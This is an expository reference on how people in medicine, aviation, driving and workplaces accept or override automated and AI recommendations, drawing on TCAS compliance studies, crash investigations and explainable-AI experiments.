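In the radiology experiment, showing doctors a ranked list of five diagnoses was less safe than showing one, even though a list leaves the choice to them. Radiologists who saw the list followed most of GPT-4's wrong first choices. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others.

Lists also did poorly in intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical-care doctors to treat difficult sepsis cases on paper. A real AI compared each patient with 100 similar past cases and estimated the risk of death under different combinations of fluid and vasopressor. One group saw the combination with the lowest risk, another saw two or three options to consider, and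 another saw one to three options to avoid. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance.

The AI performed well on sepsis patients overall but badly on complex ones like these. A doctor who always took its single recommendation would have chosen a top-rated treatment 31.8% of the time. Doctors who saw that recommendation chose one 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those given options to consider and 42.9% for those given options to avoid.

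The experiment shows that doctors can receive mostly poor advice without doing worse than they would alone. Doctors with no AI chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. Those given the single recommendation did better, but the difference wasn't quite statistically significant, so we shouldn't conclude that the recommendation improved care.

They did this partly by adjusting the advice. When the single recommendation was poor, many doctors chose a neighbouring treatment, for instance keeping the recommended amount of fluid but changing the vasopressor. They were much less likely to do so when the recommendation was good. Doctors given options to choose from became more likely to pick a listed option, whether the options were good or poor. Some found it frustrating to see conflicting options with similar estimates.

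Sivaraman and colleagues varied the format of the advice but not the reasons for it, so their result doesn't show what an explanation would add. It does show a weakness in counting overrides, because a log with only "accepted" and "rejected" would record an adjusted treatment as a rejection even though the doctor had used half of the recommendation.

The timing of the advice also matters. Xu and colleagues showed some participants the AI's diagnosis from the start and others only after they had made their own. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and doctors did worse if they had seen its answer first. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions made doctors more accurate and late ones barely helped. Both findings make sense if advice influences doctors more before they have formed an opinion, so that early advice does more to help or harm accuracy, depending on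 whether it is right.

The doctors in the simulated ward always chose their own doses first. This may have helped them stop the AI's unsafe doses more than any of the four explanations did.

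## When do pilots and drivers overrule the automation?

Unlike the doctors in the simulated ward, pilots often can't form their own view first. A pilot who receives a collision-avoidance command has about five seconds to begin a climb or descent and may not have seen the other aircraft.

### How the collision-avoidance system works

The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is required worldwide on large passenger and cargo aircraft. It tracks nearby aircraft using their transponder replies and estimates how soon each will be closest. TCAS first warns the pilots of the traffic so they can look for it and get ready. If the danger grows, it gives a command, called a resolution advisory (RA), such as "Climb, climb" or "Level off, level off". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends.

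The instruments show the pilot how to follow the command, with a red arc for the vertical speeds to avoid and often a green arc for the ones to fly. The explanation is a traffic display, a small map with the pilot's own aircraft near the centre and the threatening one as a red square, labelled with its relative height and an arrow if it is climbing or descending. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a safety study by the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, says the display is accurate to about one nautical mile in range and ten degrees in bearing on a common scale. The map shows where the other aircraft is now, but the command depends on where both aircraft will be when they are closest.

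TCAS times its commands for a pilot who responds within five seconds and then changes vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. If it changes the command, it allows only 2.5 seconds for the response. In most aircraft the pilot carries out the command by hand, so a pilot who does nothing has overridden it, whereas a refinery operator who does nothing lets the controller's action go ahead.

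Many commands are unnecessary. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, cite an analysis of US radar data in which 51% of commands came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. But obeying an unnecessary command usually just means changing altitude by a few hundred feet and calling the controller, while refusing a necessary one can lead to a midair collision.

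Refusing a right command is the worse error here, unlike in the hypothetical plant at the start of this reference, where missing a wrong action was 50 times as bad as overriding a right one. If refusing a right command is 50 times as bad as obeying a wrong one, a pilot should refuse only when at least 98% sure that the command is wrong. The real ratio is probably much higher. So pilots gain little from judging each command carefully, except when another danger is more urgent, such as a stall or ground-proximity warning, which they must put ahead of TCAS.

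### How many commands do European pilots follow?

In *What's Going On Up There?*, EUROCONTROL researchers Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) analyzed a year of radar recordings from western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. They reported about one command every 6,567 flight hours. Eight seconds after the command, pilots had reached the required vertical speed in 38% of cases. In 58%, the response was too weak or the aircraft was still moving the wrong way. Among commands that lasted at least 12 seconds, pilots had followed 55% by the 12-second point, while in 34% the response was still too weak or in the wrong direction.

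The eight-second limit is very strict, so failures to meet it don't show that most pilots reject TCAS commands. For example, an aircraft in level flight that receives a command to descend at 1,500 feet a minute must reach 25 feet a second. At an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, this takes 3.1 seconds. A pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react therefore reaches the required speed after 8.1 seconds and fails the test, even though TCAS is designed for exactly this response.

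In a later edition of the full study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) added a second method that allows for reaction time and acceleration.

| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Method allowing for reaction and acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
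| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

Michalski and Drozdowski found that most "opposite" responses were late and that truly opposite ones were infrequent. Two-thirds of all commands were to level off, often when the aircraft was climbing or descending fast. An aircraft that has halved its rate of climb is still climbing, so the strict method counts its response as opposite. For climbing aircraft told to level off, the share of "opposite" responses fell from 42% at 8 seconds to 14% at 16 seconds.

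*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary last updated in March 2025, does not decide which method is better and suggests using recordings from the aircraft to find out. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add the second method to its dashboard for airlines in 2025. Even the second method, which seems fairer to pilots, shows a weak response or none in four cases out of ten.

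Pilots in level flight responded least. Of 38 crews in level flight that received a command to climb or descend, two followed it fully and 24 did not respond within eight seconds. The sample is small, and the study did not investigate the reasons. Crews may respond less in level flight because they have no other sign that anything is wrong.

When TCAS commands a pilot to level off, the pilot often has information that TCAS lacks. Air traffic control may have cleared one aircraft to climb to one level and another to descend to a level 1,000 feet above it. Both crews intend to stop in time, but TCAS detects that the aircraft are approaching each other fast and commands one or both to level off. According to Michalski and Drozdowski, many people in aviation believe that pilots then continue to their cleared level before levelling off. Pilots who do this are usually right that no collision would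 have happened, but they can't know whether the other crew will stop too.

Weak and missing responses seem to reduce the vertical separation between aircraft in close encounters. In close encounters with a command to descend, the four crews who followed it (by the strict method) passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 407 feet. The 12 whose response was too weak averaged 295 feet, and the two who moved the opposite way averaged 60 feet. These groups are too small to give reliable averages, but the differences are in the direction we would expect.

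Airline crews followed commands more often than business aircraft crews did (59% against 40% by the more lenient method). The type of aircraft made little difference.

On an average day, 122 flights in the same airspace had no commands to follow because TCAS was out of service, and about 50 aircraft had it in a mode that gives warnings but no commands. Radar data don't show whether a crew chose that mode or forgot to change it, so these counts are an upper limit on deliberate disengagement.

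Pilots report far fewer departures from commands than radar shows. In EUROCONTROL's 2017 survey of 3,800 pilots, 36.5% had received a command in the previous five years, and the answers implied that about 11% of commands were not followed. Pilots may be reluctant to report breaking a rule, even anonymously. Those who responded slowly or weakly may also believe they followed the command.

### When the pilot can see the other aircraft

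When pilots in the survey departed from a command without a valid reason, more than 70% of the time it was because they had seen what appeared to be the other aircraft. International rules require pilots to follow the command even then, in all weather and all classes of airspace, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. US rules are looser. Londner and Moss wrote in 2017 that crews could decline a command if they had definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and could ensure safe separation.

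Looking out of the window, the easiest way to check a command, is less reliable than it seems. EUROCONTROL describes an RJ100 airliner whose crew told the tower that they had a nearby ultralight in sight. TCAS commanded a climb. The pilot judged that the ultralight was already above him and descended to pass beneath it, but it was 200 feet below him. TCAS then reversed its command to "descend", and the two aircraft passed about 130 metres apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

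In another case, the crew of a small business jet on approach could see a Cessna and ignored a command to climb. They didn't realise the Cessna was descending too. The aircraft passed each other at the same height, a fifth of a nautical mile apart. Following the command would have separated them vertically by more than 250 feet. In both cases, the crew had correctly seen an aircraft but misjudged its height or path.

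Londner and Moss studied 80,955 US encounters recorded between 2008 and 2016 in which the first command was to climb or descend. They counted the pilot as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet a minute in the commanded direction within 15 seconds, although the command called for 1,500 feet a minute.

| Situation | Share of pilots who responded |
|---|---|
| All encounters | 56% |
| Descend command, not on a parallel approach | 69% |
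| Climb command, not on a parallel approach | 58% |
| Any command on a parallel approach | 45% |
| Command to reverse a current climb or descent | 29% |
| The same reversal, on a parallel approach | 7% |

The 56% and the European 55% measure different things. The European figure mostly covers commands to level off, and a response had to reach the full vertical speed to count. European pilots fully followed only about a third of climb and descend commands, or about 70% if weak responses are included, which is close to the US figures outside parallel approaches.

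On a parallel approach, two aircraft descend side by side to neighbouring runways. TCAS often gives an unnecessary command because the aircraft are close, and the pilots often have each other in sight. Obeying a command to climb also means abandoning the landing. This helps explain why few pilots obey, and most of those who don't are probably right.

Radar data can't show directly whether pilots refuse mainly the commands that don't matter, because the data don't include what the pilot saw. Londner and Moss tested this indirectly by running nearly four million simulated encounters of a kind in which TCAS is often needed to prevent a near-collision. They gave each simulated pilot the probability of responding that the radar data predicted for that situation. The estimated collision risk was higher than when every pilot had the same average probability, which suggests that pilots in such encounters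 don't choose well which commands to refuse.

Pilots seem less likely to respond in the encounters where responding helps most. The simulation left out parallel approaches, where refusal is easiest to defend, and it couldn't account for pilots seeing the other aircraft. Still, this is some evidence against the view that pilots mostly refuse the commands they should refuse. A better guess is that they refuse commands that conflict with what they are already doing.

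### What the traffic display changes

*Pilots' Use of a Traffic Alert and Collision-Avoidance System* (Chappell, Billings and colleagues, 1989) varied the explanation directly in a study for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Sixteen three-person airline crews each flew eight flights in a Boeing 727 simulator. Four crews flew without the collision-avoidance system (TCAS). Four had its commands without a traffic display, four had a display that appeared only during a conflict, and four had a display that was always on.

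TCAS itself helped crews keep their distance from other aircraft. Crews without it came within 1,000 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of another aircraft four times in 32 flights, while crews with it never did in 96 flights.

The traffic display did not affect how quickly pilots responded to commands. They took 1.9 seconds on average. Only one of 57 responses took longer than five seconds, and all were in the right direction. Crews without the display flew somewhat more abruptly, overshooting the commanded vertical speed by about 2,270 feet a minute at the peak, compared with about 1,280 for crews with it, but their altitude changes were no larger.

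The display mainly affected what crews did before TCAS gave any command. The researchers had told crews not to manoeuvre on the basis of the display alone, because this could disrupt TCAS's calculations. Seven of the eight crews with a display did so anyway, a total of 14 times. Three of these manoeuvres were turns to avoid aircraft that did not report their altitude, and the crews' remarks show they knew TCAS could give no command for such aircraft. Their concern about these aircraft seems reasonable. Chappell and colleagues concluded that pilots will use any information they have to keep the flight safe.

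All 24 pilots with a display said it gave them confidence in the command that followed. They also rated its usefulness for spotting other aircraft at 8.3 or more out of 10, while pilots without a display gave TCAS 4.3. But crews saw about 55% of the traffic whichever equipment they had. As with the intensive-care doctors, the pilots' ratings of an explanation were a poor guide to its effect.

These pilots responded much faster than pilots on real flights appear to. They knew the study was about TCAS, had trained on it the day before, and received about one command an hour. The experiment also included no dangerous commands that a pilot should have refused. The experiment can therefore show that the map didn't slow pilots down, but not whether the map would help them catch a mistake.

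Pilots responded significantly more slowly to crossing commands, which send the aircraft through the other one's current altitude. For example, a pilot may be told to climb because an aircraft above is descending quickly. Pilots still responded to these commands within five seconds on average. Crews without a traffic display were the quickest, and those whose display appeared only during the conflict were the slowest.

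This is a small effect in a small study, but a serious incident in EUROCONTROL's report shows how a traffic display can lead a pilot to disobey a command. A Boeing 777 was descending toward 4,000 feet while a business jet, whose crew had misread their altitude limit, climbed below it. The 777 crew received a TCAS command to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, and then to descend faster. The captain saw on the display that the other aircraft was below, thought that descending would bring them closer, and levelled off. The aircraft passed half a nautical mile apart horizontally and 100 to 200 feet apart vertically.

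The map was accurate enough, and the captain read it correctly. But it showed only where the other aircraft was, and he needed to know where it would be in 20 seconds. EUROCONTROL attributed the decision to a lack of TCAS training.

Later experiments with airline pilots suggest that training is a better remedy than redesigning the map. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, used a simulator in which a controller guided pilots through busy traffic arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth. The pilots were to use their best judgement. They complied fully with the TCAS command in 68% of runs, though on average they were in compliance for 96.6% of the time a command was active. Changes to the "TSD", presumably the traffic situation display, had no significant effect, but a training programme improved compliance.

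### Showing the rule behind the alert

Another way to explain an alert is to draw the rule that triggers it. Pritchett and Hansman (1997) tried this in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, for parallel approaches in which the neighbouring aircraft might swerve across. In their earlier experiment, subjects had departed from the commands of a modified TCAS in 40% of approaches, and those approaches more often ended with the aircraft too close together. The subjects seemed to be using a worse rule than the system's for deciding when to worry.

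Pritchett and Hansman compared two rules for alerting pilots. The first was similar to the rule people use themselves, and gave an alert when the other aircraft entered a fixed forbidden zone between the two approach paths. The second, a prototype developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), detected danger better but was harder to understand because its boundary changed shape with every update. The map could show either boundary or neither, and the alert could follow either rule or be absent.

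Without an alert, the 12 subjects tended to react closer to when the displayed rule would have triggered. With alerts from the MIT rule, they reacted fastest when the map showed the matching boundary and furthest from the alert when it showed the simpler one, but this second pattern wasn't statistically significant. None of the subjects was an airline pilot.

A larger experiment, in which 45 people each completed 45 runs, supports this. Pritchett describes it in a research summary with the same title. Again, reactions were closest to the MIT alert when the map showed the MIT boundary and furthest from it when the map showed the simpler zone. Showing the MIT boundary generally led to earlier and safer decisions. Pritchett cautions that people who saw it may simply have reacted sooner, without having learned to apply the better rule.

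The result fits the 777 incident quite well. A map that seems to contradict the command can be worse than a plain map, and the familiar picture is more persuasive than the command. If designers can't show the real reason for a command, they should at least avoid showing a simpler reason to do the opposite.

Neither experiment shows that people got better at rejecting bad alerts. The researchers measured how close in time each reaction was to the alert, so a person who obeyed every alert instantly would have scored perfectly.

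Pritchett's subjects also took about five seconds on average to react after an alert. They had to decide whether the alert was right, whereas the NASA crews, who took 1.9 seconds, were mostly obeying. The tasks differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to thinking. But TCAS allows only five seconds, so a pilot who takes that long to evaluate a command has no time left to respond, even if he then agrees with it.

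### Clearer commands and automatic compliance

Changing the wording of a command may do more than explaining it. An older version of TCAS used the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to reduce their rate of climb or descent. This was the most common command, making up as many as two-thirds of the total, and EUROCONTROL found many cases in which pilots increased their rate instead. The current version says "Level off, level off", which names a manoeuvre pilots already know.

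In the later radar study, pilots flew opposite to only one of 759 level-off commands, by the more lenient method. There is no matching figure for the old wording, so we can't make a proper before-and-after comparison. Still, the result suggests that the pilots who once flew the wrong way had misunderstood the command rather than disagreed with it.

Manufacturers have also begun to automate more of the pilot's task. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* recommends a function that slows the aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its cleared level, which prevents many unnecessary commands, and another that lets the autopilot fly the command. EUROCONTROL judged that an autopilot or flight director that can fly the command is the only barrier on the flight deck that could limit the harm when pilots don't follow commands correctly.

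Pritchett and Fleming found that flying the command automatically increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it for crossing climbs. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) describes another problem. Once the danger has passed, the autopilot may revert to a mode that doesn't suit the return to the air traffic control clearance, so the pilot still has to know what the autopilot will do next, even though it flies the manoeuvre.

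### Mode confusion

An autopilot's mode determines what it does, such as holding an altitude, descending at a fixed rate or following a radio beam to the runway. Pilots select some modes, and the autopilot enters others by itself when the aircraft reaches an altitude or when the pilot moves a control. Mode confusion occurs when the pilot thinks one mode is active but another is. The pilot then sees no reason to override, because the automation appears to be doing what they asked.

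The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the July 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying selected a mode that made the aircraft begin to climb toward a higher altitude set earlier. He overrode the climb by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which controls engine power, into a "hold" mode in which it no longer maintained airspeed, but the pilot assumed it still did. The crew noticed the low speed too late to recover, and the aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died.

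The display correctly showed "HOLD", but to use that information a pilot had to look at it, remember that nothing was protecting the speed in this mode, and connect that with the approach. The crew also took too long to notice the falling airspeed, which is easier to understand. A fuller explanation of the mode would have helped only a pilot who was already looking at the display.

*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013) is a review of accidents, incident reports and observations from normal flights by a working group of US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots. The group concluded that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene, and that confusion about modes was still a common weakness. It also found that pilots regularly deal with equipment faults and other risks before these cause harm. Accident reports leave out those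 successes, so we can't use them to work out how often pilots fail to take over.

Researchers have tested explanations in a task that allows more time, choosing an airport for an emergency landing. Sadler and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement in the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner*, asked 12 airline-qualified pilots to act as ground staff diverting several aircraft at once. Software recommended an airport for each aircraft. In some scenarios the pilots saw only basic facts about the airports, in others they also saw a risk rating, and in others they saw the reasons for the rating as well.

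When given more explanation, pilots trusted the diversion planner more and were less likely to check its recommendations or choose a different airport. The planner always recommended the airport it had calculated to be best, so more agreement may well have meant better diversions. The same change would be dangerous if the planner had missed a closed runway. Pilots checked more when every available airport was risky, which is a sensible use of limited time.

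### Drivers of partly automated cars

A partly automated car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over whenever necessary. Drivers get far less training than pilots, and a car can leave its lane within a second or two.

In March 2018 a Tesla in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and into a concrete barrier's crash cushion, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash, and that the driver neither braked nor steered. A game on his phone had probably distracted him. He seems not to have noticed the car's action, so he didn't decide to accept it.

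Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, recorded 20 volunteers who each drove a partly automated car for a month. By the end, drivers with automated steering were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using it, such as taking both hands off the wheel or handling a phone. The sample is small, and a driver with both hands off the wheel may still notice hazards. But the drivers became less attentive as they gained experience, a change that a test on their first day would have missed.

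Spoken explanations can help drivers who are listening. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo and colleagues (2015) played drivers a message just before a simulated car braked automatically. The message could describe the action ("The car is braking") or give the reason ("Obstacle ahead").

People who heard only what the car was doing drove worst. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, and drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely but liked it less, perhaps because there was more to take in. Drivers can also check a short reason such as "Obstacle ahead" by looking at the road. However, the study measured how safely people drove, not whether they overruled the car when it braked unnecessarily.

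Drivers in Koo's experiment get the message as the event happens, whereas Seppelt and Lee's display shows braking limits continuously and can prompt a driver to take over before an emergency.

### When is there no time for an explanation?

A test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the car kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross its path. It alerted the operator, who had been looking at a phone, with 0.2 seconds left. That was too late for any explanation to help, but five seconds might have been enough for a short warning such as "Unknown object ahead", if it had made the operator look up.

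An explanation is usable only if the person has time to notice it, understand it and act. For the aircraft in level flight, the manoeuvre alone takes about three seconds after the pilot reacts. If a pilot needs two seconds simply to obey, as in the NASA simulator, at most three of the five seconds allowed are left for reading, and using all three leaves no margin for a slow start. A changed command allows only 2.5 seconds, which leaves almost no time to read.

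Giving operators the explanation earlier may not make them more likely to follow the command. TCAS usually gives a traffic warning before the command, so the crew has time to look at the map. But pilots in EUROCONTROL's survey were no more likely to follow a command when a warning had come first, and most of the NASA crews with a map used the extra time to start their own manoeuvres. Early information gives people time to form a plan, which the later command may contradict.

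Training can give pilots the explanation even earlier. A pilot who has practised crossing commands already knows why TCAS might send him down toward an aircraft below, so he doesn't have to work it out from a map in five seconds. Airlines can also explain commands after the flight. EUROCONTROL recommends that they use recordings from the aircraft to monitor how crews respond and give them feedback. A captain who refused a command could then see how much separation it would have given him, and take as long as he needs to understand the reason for it.

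## What happens when explanations are varied in real work?

Airlines and hospitals keep good records of how people respond to automated commands and alerts, but researchers can't use them to isolate the effect of an explanation, because systems that give reasons usually differ from those that don't in other ways, such as accuracy, operator training and the stakes.

Accuracy alone can change how people behave. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people put in less effort as an AI improves, so a better AI can lead to worse joint decisions. He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters who each reviewed 44 résumés. If a company introduces a more accurate model together with explanations and overrides then fall, the explanations may have persuaded the staff, the staff may have stopped checking, or there may have been fewer mistakes to override.

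In *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), officers at a small-business lender decided on applications after seeing an AI's recommendation. They added more to profits when they gathered "soft" information, the kind that doesn't fit in a form, and less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms. But nobody varied what the officers knew about the AI's reasons. Lending records are also incomplete, because a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

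Experiments inside working organisations come closer. Most of them are commercial and test advice, so they are an imperfect guide to control rooms.

### Stock allocation at Tapestry

Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, employs allocators who decide how many of each product to send to each store. If they send too few, the store runs out (a stockout). *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two models that recommended quantities to the allocators.

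For half of the decisions, the recommendation was a weighted average of the store's sales over the previous three weeks, which an allocator could calculate by hand. Suppose a store sold 6, 4 and then 10 handbags, and the weights were 20%, 30% and 50%. The model would recommend 7.4, or about 7 bags. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that looked for patterns in 16 weeks of data, including promotions and holidays, and the allocators couldn't follow how it worked.

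When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more of the recommendations from the model they couldn't understand, and they also did better with it. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from MIT's business school, that overruling the understandable model led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

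To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. They concluded that allocators engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting", rejecting an understandable algorithm's recommendation because they overestimated their own understanding of a complex process. Both models gave recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement. With the simple model, allocators could look for the source of the conflict, and they often made up a story that connected the inputs to the output.

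In the handbag example, an allocator might remember that a tour group came in last week, decide that the 10 was a fluke, and send 4 bags. The allocator could be right about the fluke, but knowing exactly how the average works doesn't show how many people will want a handbag next week.

The machine-learning model was too opaque for allocators to take apart in this way. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm", because people who are unsure often take guidance from others with similar experience. According to Brown, the researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of the colleagues' involvement and the model's opacity.

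### Did understanding the model cause the bad overrides?

The Tapestry result is weaker evidence against explanations than it first appears. The experiment compared two different models, rather than one model with and without an explanation, and colleagues had helped build only the opaque one. It included neither an understandable model that colleagues had tested nor an opaque one that they hadn't, so it can't separate the effect of understanding a model from the effect of colleagues' involvement.

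The models also used different information. An allocator who knows that a promotion starts on Friday has a good reason to overrule a three-week average, which does not account for promotions. Some of the extra overrides were therefore probably correct.

DeStefano and colleagues argue that the overrides did harm on balance, and their case depends on their claim that the two models performed at a similar level. Two models can easily be similar on average but differ on the products with the most uncertain demand, which is where the effect appeared. If the machine-learning model was somewhat better for those products, stores would have run out less often with it even if allocators had overruled both models equally.

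Acceptance rates and sales also don't show what share of bad recommendations allocators rejected, or what share of good ones. Allocators may have caught more of the simple model's mistakes but still lost money by rejecting many more of its good recommendations.

Plant operators seem to do the opposite, returning to manual control because they don't understand a move. The two findings are compatible if people override whatever conflicts with their own judgement unless something stops them. At Tapestry, the colleagues' endorsement may well have stopped them. Liu and colleagues (2023) found a similar influence among drivers on a ride-sharing platform, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a survey of papers in *Management Science*. Drivers were less likely to follow advice on where to wait for passengers when it contradicted their experience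 or what other drivers were doing. The finding doesn't show whether they were right to refuse the advice.

### The same recommendations with and without reasons

A better test gives everyone the same recommendations and adds an explanation for some. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test at a Siemens electronics factory. The 48 workers on one shift each inspected 200 product images for faults such as missing components. They all saw a picture of a faultless product and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. Some also saw a heatmap showing where the AI had located a possible defect.

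The researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. In the table, d' and c are approximate because they come from each group's average rates.

| Group | Wrong predictions overruled (H) | Right predictions overruled (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 2.6 | 0.21 |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 96.9% | 1.4% | 4.1 | 0.17 |
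| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 50.8% | 17.9% | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The factory result is the best workplace evidence that an explanation can help people override correctly. Workers with the heatmap caught more of the AI's mistakes and rejected fewer of its correct predictions, while their threshold hardly moved. They took about five seconds per image, no longer than workers without the heatmap. The heatmap was probably easy to check because workers could compare the marked spot with the picture of the faultless product.

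However, the result is based on few AI mistakes. The AI's accuracy on faulty and faultless products implies that it was wrong on between 3 and 14 of the 200 images. The session also lasted at most 35 minutes, so it can't show whether workers would still check the marked spots after months of mostly correct predictions.

The workers also contributed little. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, compared with 96.3% for workers with the heatmap and 88.6% for workers with only the score. Most of the heatmap's benefit came from keeping workers from making the AI's results worse.

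The heatmap made radiologists more accurate too, raising their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. The gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct predictions, as they overruled fewer of its wrong ones. A heatmap can show a radiologist where to look, but it is still difficult to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion.

Written reasons did less well in an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 entries should advance. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of them were experts and 156 were community screeners, and the entries were proposals for a health equity prize. One group worked without AI. Another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass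 or fail each entry, and a third saw the same recommendation with written reasons.

Screeners followed the AI's recommendations more often when they saw its reasons, but their decisions were no better than those of screeners who saw only the recommendation. Compliance was especially high when the AI advised rejection. The widely quoted 19-percentage-point increase in agreement with the AI, reported in the abstract of Lane and Boussioux (2025), compares people who had AI help with people who had none. It therefore includes the effect of simply seeing a recommendation and is not mainly a measure of the effect of explanations.

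A later version of the research is less favourable to explanations. The 2025 version found that both groups with AI beat the people working alone, but Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that bare recommendations improved decisions and recommendations with reasons did not. Both versions found that adding reasons increased compliance without improving decisions. The later one also found that reasons suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a bad recommendation, and that screeners given reasons turned down more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. The standard of correctness was the panel's opinion, though, and a project the panel liked could still fail.

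Explanations may also take attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a test of a prototype that advised on nurses' shift plans. Participants liked the explanations and looked at them, but looked less at the plan. They accepted about as much advice as before, with about the same confidence. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether they refused the right advice.

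### Loan officers who had something to check

Explanations had better results at a large Asian microloan company. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang varied both the explanations and the amount of information that loan evaluators received about applicants. Decisions improved significantly when evaluators had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias. Lu and Zhang think it made people reconsider their first judgement and notice relationships in the data that they had overlooked.

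This makes sense if the explanation directs people to evidence they can examine. An evaluator who reads that an applicant's spending pattern is risky can do little with that unless the spending records are on the screen. As with the dermatologists, though, the gain could come entirely from accepting more of the good recommendations.

Wang and colleagues (2025) also varied the amount of information and whether evaluators saw the algorithm's rationale. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue*, evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone in all four combinations. An evaluator who accepted everything would only have matched the algorithm, so the overrides must have helped on balance, even when evaluators saw no rationale. The benefit was greater when evaluators used inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a sign that a recommendation was flawed.

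ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with Tian Lu about the experiment, reports that loan officers were more accurate and fairer when someone encouraged them to question the AI. Managers can encourage this without any explanation of the model.

Whether an override is correct can also depend on who is judging. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants playing loan officers were more likely to override a profit-maximising recommendation when the explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers. A lender interested only in profit would call those false overrides. When bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations.

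### Job centres

Public employment services have run experiments of this kind with their own staff. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) studied six job centres in a European country between October 2019 and June 2020. An algorithm rated each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. Counsellors kept or overrode the rating, then scored their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. At three of the centres, counsellors also saw the six features that had contributed most to the algorithm's rating.

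The researchers used the final ratings to work out which features counsellors relied on, such as age or a social integration subsidy. They then tested whether counsellors were more confident when the explanation listed the same features. Confidence was 0.28 points higher when at least four features matched than when none did, after subtracting the corresponding difference at the centres without explanations. The gain was only 0.03 when at least four matches were compared with two or fewer.

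Wan and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, reading evidence as support for what one already believes. A counsellor who thinks older people struggle to find work sees "aged over 56" on the list and takes it as confirmation. But the list shows what affected the algorithm's rating and isn't independent evidence about the labour market.

The same thing happened when counsellors overruled the algorithm. When they had raised the risk rating, their confidence was about a quarter of a point higher if the explanation contained at least two features, such as not being an EU citizen, that typically led counsellors to raise it. So an explanation of the algorithm's rating could make people surer that they were right to reject it.

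The experiment measured confidence, so it doesn't show whether the overrides were correct or whether explanations made them more common. There are also only 20 ways to divide six centres into two groups of three, so a chance difference between centres is hard to rule out. Wan and colleagues reply that the effect grew as the difference in matching features grew, which a difference between centres wouldn't easily explain. This is a fair point, but their estimate of what counsellors believed came from ratings made after seeing the algorithm's answer.

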